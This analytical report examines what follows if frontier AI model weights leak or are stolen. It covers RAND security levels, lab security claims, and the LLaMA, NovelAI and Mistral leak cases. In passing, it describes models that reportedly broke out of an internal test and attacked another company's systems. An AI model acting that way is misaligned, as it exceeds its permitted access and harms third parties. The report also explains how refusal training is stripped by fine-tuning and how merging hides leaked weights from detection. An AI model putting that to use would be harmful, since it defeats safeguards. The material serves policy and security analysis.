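# Strategic Consequences of an Unplanned Public Release of Frontier AI Model Weights

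## What it means for frontier weights to become public

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the company that made it. Frontier companies, whose models match or exceed the best that exist at the time, therefore mostly keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. A leak happens when the weights reach the public without the developer's consent.

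Public release of frontier weights has become a more important subject as models have gained abilities with military and criminal uses. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the rating to the model's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Nobody has yet seen the weights of a model in that class become public, so researchers reason from partial precedents, including weaker models that leaked, stolen hacking tools, and strong models that developers published on purpose.

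### The file and what it saves its holder

RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, explains why a thief would want them more than anything else a laboratory owns. Whoever copies the weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. Training a leading model takes a vast amount of computing, a huge body of text and many unpublished methods. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and costs have risen since.

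The holder of a copy then needs the model's architecture and hardware for inference, which means running the trained model to get answers. For models of GPT-4's generation, RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The architecture is the plan for how the numbers in the weights fit together. RAND does not treat it as much of a barrier, because it is a small piece of information that many employees remember and that an expert might infer from the structure of the weights.

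The size of the weights offers some protection against theft until they leave the developer's network. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights." Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed. A thief inside a monitored network has to get all of that out undetected, and the first of the ten security controls on Anthropic's list is a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Once the weights are outside, their size no longer protects them, because they fit on an ordinary hard disk and file-sharing networks can distribute them in pieces.

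### Having an account and having a copy

When customers use a model through an account, their requests go to servers that the developer controls. The developer can read, refuse and record those requests, and can close the account. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that once people can download the weights, more of them have access to the model, and they can alter it more deeply and run and adapt it on their own machines. Zhang adds that the developer can no longer withdraw the model, see what people do with it or moderate that use.

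An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 illustrates the value of those lost powers. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and could check its logs to see what the contractors had done. The contractors took no weights. If they had, Anthropic would have had no key to cancel and no logs of their later use.

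The two situations differ most in their safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, screens traffic with classifiers (separate programs), later reviews suspicious activity, treats accounts that look risky more strictly, and has a restricted programme for the most advanced cyber work. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. The other safeguards depend on OpenAI's software and staff, so a copy of the weights would not include them.

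Refusal training does not hold up well on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review supported by expert nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how users of downloadable models remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour they want, at a small fraction of the original cost. Removing harmful material from the training data works about ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. Developers who plan to keep their weights private have much less reason to accept that loss than those who plan to publish, and the report warns that stolen weights could come without any of these mitigations.

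A public model and a restricted one can differ only in their safeguards. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public but limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its skill at cyberattack. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's disclosures. Fable runs behind broader classifiers, but anyone who stole its weights would have the restricted model too.

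A public release of weights cannot be undone. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but determined people will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix flaws in copies it does not control.

Some developers publish weights deliberately because the same properties have real benefits, and a leak would bring those benefits too. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient data to anyone, a small team can adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, and independent researchers can study its internal workings.

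### Four events that people confuse

In a public leak, everyone with the hardware to run the model gains something. Those who were furthest behind gain the most: countries with no leading laboratory, small companies, criminals, and academic and security researchers. A rival that already has an equally good model gains far less. The developer loses its exclusive control of the model, though it keeps its chips, its customers and its staff.

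Theft here means that one actor secretly obtains a copy of the weights and keeps it private. The thief has good reason to stay quiet, because publishing would give the model to its own rivals and alert the victim. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary on unreleased models, describes a scenario that worries American strategists, in which China steals a system able to automate research, uses its larger energy supply to run it, and reverses the balance of technological power. The scenario assumes a very capable model and enough chips to exploit it, but it suggests that a secret theft may shift power between states more than a leak would, since a leak also reaches the victim's allies. Anthropic has made a related point in the debate over open models, that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services.

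Both a leak and a planned open-weight release make model weights permanently available online. In a planned release, however, the developer chooses the timing, writes a licence, and can test in advance what attackers could do with the model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. After a leak, outsiders do that testing on a model already in circulation. A planned release also brings the developer users and improves its reputation.

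Other leaks expose documents or code but not weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models, as AI Frontiers recounts. Information like that saves time for the few organisations that already have the chips and data to train a frontier model. It is nearly useless to a criminal because it doesn't include a model to run.

Two other kinds of news story can cause the same confusion. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The method, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. It produces an imitation, and the supply of outputs ends if the developer manages to close the accounts used to collect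 them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face during internal testing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, reported this under a headline about models that "escape". The models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, which is alarming for other reasons but did not give anyone their weights.

### How weights could get out

Some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and an employee could copy them for money, out of conviction or under pressure. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require reading the full weights, so a laboratory can provide access through interfaces that make the weights harder to copy. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request for access.

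Partners and customers increase the number of people who may have access to the weights. Anthropic serves its main models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. This is hard to dispute as a general principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on what a host's employees can access, which outsiders cannot see.

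Weights could also become public through a simple mistake, a route that is probably underrated. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In 2026 Anthropic found that a wrongly set flag had switched off both its biological-weapons filters for contractor traffic and the logging that would have revealed the problem. The filters were off for nearly a year, across some 133 million exchanges. Neither error exposed weights, but they show that a faulty setting can stay in place for a long time at a company that takes security seriously.

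Outside intruders have too many ways in to list in full, but Anthropic sorts them into six families, from compromised laptops and tampered suppliers to physical attack. In its August report, the company expected the pressure to grow. New data centres of uneven security add places to attack, and stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers make it harder to extract a model's abilities through ordinary accounts. A theft can also lead to a public leak, because a state that has stolen weights may have them stolen in turn, or may decide that publishing them would hurt its opponent more than itself.

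### Security levels and what the laboratories claim

RAND's study supplied the scale that most of the field now uses. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it sorted attackers into five grades of capability, listed the ways each might reach the weights, and estimated how feasible each route was for each grade. From this it built five security levels, each meant to hold against a stronger kind of attacker:

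- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops the standard operations of the leading state hacking services.
- SL5 stops the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. AI Frontiers compares its measures to those that protect nuclear weapons.

The laboratories' claims do not correspond exactly to this scale. Google said in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". Under its own standard, ASL-3, Anthropic aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers. The standard excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, around ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic stated this position in February 2026 and again in August, when it added that no frontier developer can yet keep these attackers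 out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption of the saved weights and tighter access controls. An outside blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that the frontier companies are broadly at SL3.

These estimates differ by about one security level, and all of them put security below the level needed to stop a determined state. Anthropic has a motive to say that its competitors are no better protected, but its admission about its own security is against its interest and seems credible. For models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry, but states that the company cannot commit unconditionally to following that recommendation alone. Bengio and colleagues add that some of the necessary work, such as securing hardware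 supply chains, would probably take years.

### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That appears not to have changed, since news coverage up to early December 2026 has reported no confirmed case, despite a series of other security failures at the leading companies.

By RAND's count in 2024, a model that ranked among the best of its day had leaked irreversibly once, or arguably twice. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral. In both cases the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, so nobody had to break in.

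The record of public leaks is more reliable than the record of thefts. If the weights of a current frontier model were circulating publicly, people would be running them and saying so. A competent theft leaves no such trace, and the victim may never notice it or may prefer not to disclose it. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that the law treat unauthorised copying of weights as a "critical safety incident", which would at least oblige companies to report the thefts they discover. Although the absence of confirmed thefts is good evidence that no thief has published a frontier model, it is rather weak evidence that no state has stolen one.

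### What decides how much a leak matters

Much depends on the leak's marginal effect, the difference between the leaked model and what people could already download or soon would have. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. By that estimate, leaking an ordinary commercial model would bring public capability forward by some months. They also caution that a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

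The leak of an unreleased model could bring a bigger jump. Anthropic disclosed one such model, called Model 2, in August 2026 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The size of the jump depends on the measure. The blogger thezvi estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 was ahead by roughly a month of progress on Anthropic's general index. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had faced, it solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A leak of Model 2 might have helped a competing laboratory a good deal while changing little for a casual user.

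Access to hardware also matters. Storing several terabytes is cheap, but running a model of that size at useful speed takes the sort of machines found in data centres, and RAND's low price per token is based on using them. Many more people can therefore download a leaked model than can use it fully, and states and large companies are over-represented among those who can use it fully. Renting from a cloud provider lets more people run the model, but it also gives the provider a chance to notice that they are doing so.

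Whether defenders can adapt in time is harder to judge. In a normal release, the months between a model's first internal use and its public launch give them a head start, which AI Frontiers calls an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic deliberately held its Mythos models back from general release while a programme called Project Glasswing helped to secure critical software. A leak ends the buffer immediately. Defenders get the same model as attackers, and some argue that wide access favours the side with more people looking for flaws. Zhang doubts this, at least for the near future, because defenders have to cover every way in while an attacker needs only one, and because early polling of experts leans towards offence in the short term. The answer probably varies by field. A software company can fix a flaw within days if its customers install the update, while measures such as screening orders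 for synthetic DNA depend on many firms and governments acting together.

The reactions of rivals and governments may last longer than the release's other effects. A competitor that sees a leader's advantage vanish might relax, or it might decide the race is open again and drop its precautions. Anthropic has not bound itself to its own industry-wide recommendations because it fears something similar, that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace for everyone. Governments could tighten security, restrict chips or take control of the laboratories, perhaps in a hurry. AI Frontiers cites the example of American nuclear power, where public fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules so strict that construction of new plants stalled until 2013.

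## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for the weights. A week later the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. This was the earlier of the leaks RAND counted, and the weeks after it are unusually well documented, so it gives a fairly detailed picture of what people do with a capable model once they have a copy.

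### From application form to torrent

Meta restricted access to LLaMA because an earlier open release had gone badly. In November 2022 its research group, FAIR, released Galactica, a language model for science whose weights anyone could download. Galactica cited papers that did not exist and produced text on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's researchers shut it down after three days of criticism. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes the caution that followed. When someone asked why LLaMA would not be open to all, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that last time "people threw vitriol at our face".

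LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered them under a licence for non-commercial research, and the company decided case by case which academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have them. Successful applicants received the files themselves rather than access through Meta's servers, so Meta depended on every recipient to keep them private.

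On 3 March, someone posted a link to a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. More torrents soon appeared. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* noted that one person had filed a request on Meta's code page asking the company to add the link. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

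Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that by 8 March the company had also said it would continue with open research.

Meanwhile, Meta was sending takedown requests. In one notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and complained about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub could take such pages offline but had no control over the torrents. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the effort to contain the model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Other developers have had the same problem after later leaks.

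### Running LLaMA on a laptop

LLaMA's design made it unusually useful to people without a data centre. Beyond a certain point, developers get a better model from a given training budget by building a larger model than by training a small one for longer. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained past that point. They reasoned that a company pays to train a model once but pays to run it every day, so a smaller model trained for longer can be cheaper overall. Their 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size, and it ran on a single data-centre chip.

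On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a volunteer developer in Sofia, removed the need for that chip by releasing llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an Apple laptop. In his notes, he described it as "hacked in an evening". It relied on quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Models of this kind normally use 16 bits per weight, so 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes. With four bits, each weight can take only one of 16 values, which the program scales to fit the weights around it. This shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size but makes it a little less accurate.

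In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the two smallest LLaMA models on a personal laptop, with file sizes of 4 gigabytes and just under 8 gigabytes. By his account, even if OpenAI had released GPT-3, running it would have required several specialised chips costing more than $8,000 each.

Within three days of llama.cpp's release, others had the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, and on a Pixel 6 phone. Both were too slow to be useful, taking about 10 seconds per token on the Raspberry Pi and 26 on the phone. By early May, a Google researcher reported running language models on the same phone at five tokens per second.

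### Why fine-tuning cost so little

The leaked models were hard to use as chatbots. Meta had trained them only to continue a piece of text, so a question might produce more questions instead of an answer. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) showed in *Alpaca* how to change this for less than $600. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written, and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight A100s, the standard data-centre chip of the time, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times, though the judges were five of the project's student authors.

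A team from several universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website and trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. Training took one day on eight A100s and cost about $300.

These prices were possible because Meta had already paid for the initial training, which is the expensive stage. In that stage, a model acquires its grasp of language and most of its knowledge from a trillion or more tokens of text. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it which of its existing abilities people want it to use. Touvron and colleagues reported 82,432 chip-hours for training the smallest LLaMA, while Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24, about 1/3,400 as many. For Vicuna, the fraction was roughly 1/700.

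Training the largest LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 chips. At about $4 per chip-hour, the price implied by Alpaca's bill, that run would have cost about $4 million. Meta's whole development effort lasted around five months and would have cost about $25 million at the same price, based on the energy figures that Touvron and colleagues published.

A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, brought fine-tuning down to home computers. A model's weights sit in large tables. In the smallest LLaMA, a typical table *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a correction, so that the model uses

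*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and only a few columns, and *A* has the same few rows and 4,096 columns. With eight of each, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than *W*. The computer needs much less memory to train them, and the finished correction is a small file that people can pass around separately from the model. Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, used LoRA to reproduce Alpaca within hours on a single gaming graphics card.

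Some cheap fine-tuned models would have appeared without the leak. Stanford, as VentureBeat pointed out, had Meta's permission to use the LLaMA weights for Alpaca. The leak did increase the number of people who could build on such models. The Stanford group published its method and data but asked Meta for guidance before releasing its weights. The Vicuna team got round the licence by using LMSYS's *FastChat* to distribute only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to their own copy of LLaMA, which anyone could get after 3 March.

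Interest was wide. By early April, users had made more than 2,400 copies of the Alpaca code to modify, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

### How close the copies came to ChatGPT

The Vicuna team said in its announcement that its model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. It had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to score both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code, but many readers remembered only the percentage.

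*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, 2023) tested models of this type more strictly. Paid raters judged them competitive with ChatGPT, but in narrower automatic tests they closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy, and people comparing answers by eye tended to miss the difference.

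Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, roughly indicate the size of the remaining gap. The scores come from Touvron and colleagues and from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which was published in the same month as the leak.

| Model | Correct answers | Public access to weights in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 35.1% | Leaked |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 46.9% | Leaked |
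| LLaMA, 65 billion | 63.4% | Leaked |
| Google's PaLM | 69.3% | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | None |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | None |

The models that ran comfortably on laptops were the two weakest in the table.

Gudibande concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from further imitation of closed ones. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the Alpaca project, told The Stanford Daily much the same, calling the base model "a key bottleneck". If they are right, a leak is worth much more than distillation to developers who are behind, because it gives them the base model, which a few hundred dollars of imitation data cannot. The quality of the leaked model would also set a rough limit on what comes afterwards, at least until somebody trains a better one.

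### The "no moat" memo and what rivals did

At least one Google researcher thought the leak had fundamentally changed competition in AI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the researcher's internal memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after an anonymous person had shared it on a public chat server. The researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, because volunteers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

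The researcher argued that thousands of people making small changes to one shared model would outpace a company that retrained a very large model from scratch, because LoRA made each improvement cheap and improvements could be stacked. Customers would not pay for a restricted product once a free one was about as good, and tight control would only make the free one more attractive. The researcher therefore concluded that Google should publish some weights itself. The memo named Meta as "the one clear winner", since volunteers were improving a model with Meta's architecture and Meta could put their work straight into its products.

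Patel and Ahmad published the memo but said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. The memo's author was right that outsiders would make models smaller and easier to adapt, and much faster than large companies expected. But the author mostly accepted claims of near-parity with ChatGPT, which the work described by Gudibande later that month undercut. The commercial prediction has also failed so far. More than three years later, the leading companies still keep their best weights private, and customers still pay for access.

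Google and OpenAI did not become more open after the leak. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in May 2023, a Google vice president, Zoubin Ghahramani, said the company wanted to "think more carefully" about publishing details or code. OpenAI had already withheld the technical details of GPT-4. In March, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called the company's earlier openness "wrong" (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT's success had made both companies more secretive before LLaMA leaked, so the leak probably contributed little to their secrecy.

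There is even less sign that the leak made AI companies hurry. Google was rushing to answer ChatGPT well before March 2023. Hashimoto did not expect Alpaca to change how companies with a financial interest in language models behaved towards one another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about a different kind of race, one "from maximal control to maximal diffusion of models", in which companies that were behind would give models away to stand out. Meta was the company most likely to do this.

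### Did the leak make Meta open?

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use, including commercially. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly Meta's largest competitors, needed special permission. Meta did not release the training data.

The best evidence that the leak contributed comes from Goldman's interviews with the people involved. LeCun said demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People sent messages to LeCun, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, saying that an open model could create an entire industry. Law firms and health companies, for example, could adapt such a model while keeping control of their own data. The executives began to debate the next release in weekly calls. Some feared legal trouble if a criminal used the model,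 and others asked how Meta would charge for something it had given away. Zuckerberg made the final decision.

The position of Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, also changed. In April 2023, after the leak, Pineau told VentureBeat that many people would have liked LLaMA to be completely open, but said, "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today". By the summer Pineau was among those pressing for a wide release of Llama 2. Meta evidently had no settled plan in the spring for the wide release it made in July.

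There are good reasons to doubt that the leak was the main cause. LeCun had made openness a condition of considering the job in 2013, Meta had given away important AI software for years, and Galactica had been open too, so LLaMA's restricted release was the exception. Meta also had a commercial motive unrelated to the leak. It made its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so giving models away cost it little and made it harder for OpenAI or Google to control a technology it needed. Zuckerberg had long resented the power of Apple's and Google's app stores over Meta's products. GZERO Media traces the choice to frustration at ChatGPT's success and a proposal from LeCun. It places both in early 2023, however, so they explain the first LLaMA better than the looser licence of the second.

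The leak most likely led Meta to release its models openly sooner and on more generous terms, though the company was already inclined to do so. Executives could see that developers badly wanted the model, that no disaster had followed in the first few months, and that an application form did not keep people out. This account is uncertain because it relies on Meta's own leaders looking back at a decision that had turned out well, and because LeCun had argued for openness all along.

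Llama 2 also reached people whom the leak had not. In March, Willison had predicted that LLaMA would remain a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the licence. Hobbyists could ignore the ban on commercial use with far less risk than a bank could. By late 2024 Goldman Sachs and AT&T were using Llama, and its versions had more than 600 million downloads. The largest Llama 3 model, from July 2024, matched or beat the best closed models on several tests. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst who follows Meta, thought the company would have taken much longer to catch up without outside developers. This evidence gives some support to the memo's claim that Meta won, though it concerns the licensed releases more than the leak.

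Meta's commitment to open-source AI always had conditions. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that the company would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. In December 2024, Meta vice president Manohar Paluri still told a conference that progress would come "only" through open source, Fortune (2024) reported. LeCun, the strongest advocate of open source inside the company, left in November 2025 after a growing rift with Zuckerberg, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*.

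By May 2026, Meta's lawyers had sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small project that works with models on users' own machines. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests that the dispute probably concerns Llama's licence, though the exact claims are not public. By then Meta also had Chinese competitors, such as DeepSeek, that published strong models.

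### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for technology and law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. Hawley's office published the full text in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had handed out the weights with so little protection that it "should have known" they would spread, and that it seemed to have made no serious assessment of what would happen if they did.

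They fairly summarised the case for openness, including outside research on safety and the danger that a few companies would dominate AI. But they thought that centralised models were, at that stage, easier to update and to control when abused. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

The letter ended with nine questions and a deadline of 15 June. The senators asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted the recipients, whether it was tracking misuse, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead. Hosting the model itself would have let Meta keep the files while preserving much of the research benefit, although some studies of a model's internal workings need the weights.

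The letter had no legal force and did not change Meta's direction. Zuckerberg told staff the same month that the company remained committed to an open approach. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with far fewer restrictions than the release the senators had complained about.

### Predicted and documented misuse

Warnings followed the leak within days. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks". Willison listed romance scams, fake news and automated radicalisation among the likely harms. According to CyberScoop, the model could easily be used for spam and disinformation, but more specialised harm would need skilled fine-tuning.

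Three months later, the senators could name two incidents. In the first, some people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The second involved Alpaca, whose public demonstration Stanford had closed on 21 March, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. A Stanford researcher had got Alpaca to give advice on disposing of a body and to produce racist text, and told colleagues that releasing it was like leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". The result was alarming, but it came from a test and nobody was harmed. The letter's examples of malware, phishing and fraud all involved ChatGPT, a closed model.

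In November 2024, Reuters reported the most serious use on record, by China's army, which had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Goldman mentions the report but does not specify whether that version was the leaked one or a later one that Meta released deliberately. The difference hardly matters for a foreign military, since neither Meta's licence nor its application form could have stopped it from using the model.

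The documented harm is much smaller than people predicted. This does not prove the leak was harmless, because a scam message carries no sign of the model that wrote it, and Meta had no logs of what people did with their copies.

ChatGPT was already free to use, and criminals were already getting it to help with phishing despite its filters, so LLaMA probably had only a modest additional effect on that kind of crime. LeCun similarly argued that anyone could already write disinformation and that it should be stopped on the social networks that spread it. This argument applies reasonably well to spam and propaganda, but much less well to a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because that harm does not depend on reaching an audience.

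### Where the likeness to a frontier leak fails

LLaMA was the most powerful language model that the public could download in March 2023, but it was well behind the best closed models. No leading company lost its advantage, and no government learned much about the frontier from the leaked weights. Touvron and colleagues had already published the architecture and training recipe, and had used only publicly available data. A leak of GPT-4 in the same month would have been a much better test of how rivals and states react to losing control of a frontier model's weights.

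Meta had shared the weights with an unknown number of outsiders, so the leak is also weak evidence of how likely weights are to leak from a company that shares them with nobody.

A frontier model would also be much larger than LLaMA. The biggest LLaMA originally took up about 130 gigabytes, and the smallest fitted on a phone after quantisation. A two-terabyte frontier model quantised to a quarter of its size would still need about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than a laptop has. The burst of activity in March 2023 depended on thousands of people being able to experiment at home. After a frontier leak, hobbyists might have to wait for someone with data-centre hardware to distil a smaller version.

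A leak of a current frontier model would be more dangerous than the LLaMA leak in one respect. LLaMA was a raw base model, and volunteers spent weeks training it to follow instructions. A current frontier model would already be trained to follow instructions, use tools and carry out long tasks, so whoever obtained it would only have to remove the refusal training.

Finally, the leak did little harm to Meta's business. Meta did not sell access to LLaMA, and it gained developers, publicity and free improvements. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue "like it does for closed providers". OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else has. A leak would leave them competing with copies of their own product, and they would have much less reason to release a successor openly, as Meta did with Llama 2.

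## Attempts to undo leaks at NovelAI, Mistral and Anthropic

Before Meta's leak, NovelAI, a small subscription service, had to compete with leaked copies of its own product, a problem Meta avoided. NovelAI launched a paid generator of anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022, according to Nieman Lab. Three days later it announced that someone had broken into its GitHub account. The image model and its surrounding code were soon circulating as a torrent.

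### NovelAI's weights in other people's models

The leaked model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an image model that its makers had released for public download that August. It ran on a gaming graphics card, so hobbyists could now use the model NovelAI's subscribers paid for without paying themselves.

They also merged the leaked model with other models by averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other. If a weight is 0.10 in the leaked model and 0.20 in another, a merge with 30% of the leaked model sets it to 0.17. Merging works when both models started from the same original, because matching weights then have roughly the same function. It needs no training and takes minutes on a home computer. A variant subtracts Stable Diffusion's weights from the leaked model's, which isolates what NovelAI's training added, and adds the difference to a third model.

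Merging a leaked model with another changes nearly all of its numbers, so a hosting site that searches for exact copies will miss the result. Fine-tuning has the same effect, since even a little further training shifts most of the weights slightly. People then merge the merged models again. After five rounds of equal mixing with unrelated models, the leaked weights make up about 3% of the result, and whoever uploads it may not know they are there. Hobbyists call this laundering, and they estimate that most of the anime-style models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 descended from NovelAI's.

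Some trace of the leaked weights usually survives in models derived from them. The owner can subtract Stable Diffusion's weights from those of the leaked model and those of a suspect model, then check whether the two sets of changes point in the same direction. With around a billion weights, unrelated changes almost never line up by chance, so this check can detect even a small contribution from the leaked model. But two models trained on similar drawings will also resemble each other somewhat, and a match does not show who in a long chain of uploaders knew where the weights came from. NovelAI would have had to test uploads one by one, and each success would have removed only one file from one site.

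NovelAI recovered its position by training a better model. In November 2023, 13 months after the leak, it released a third version of its image model, built on a newer and larger base. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a guide written for enthusiasts, has a section on why the new model was "so much better than current local models", meaning the ones people ran at home. NovelAI's losses in the meantime are hard to estimate because it does not publish its revenue and the product was three days old when it leaked, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The company also could not count on much sympathy. Nieman Lab describes rumours on Twitter that the generator simply lifted illustrators' work from the internet.

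### What Mistral's watermark did

The second leak in RAND's count came from a customer. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The page listed the same prompt format that Mistral's models used, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The Decoder reported that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model whose weights Mistral had published, in most early tests. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company kept private.

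Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed the guess. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, he blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start work with a few selected customers. Mistral had finished the main training about four months before the leak.

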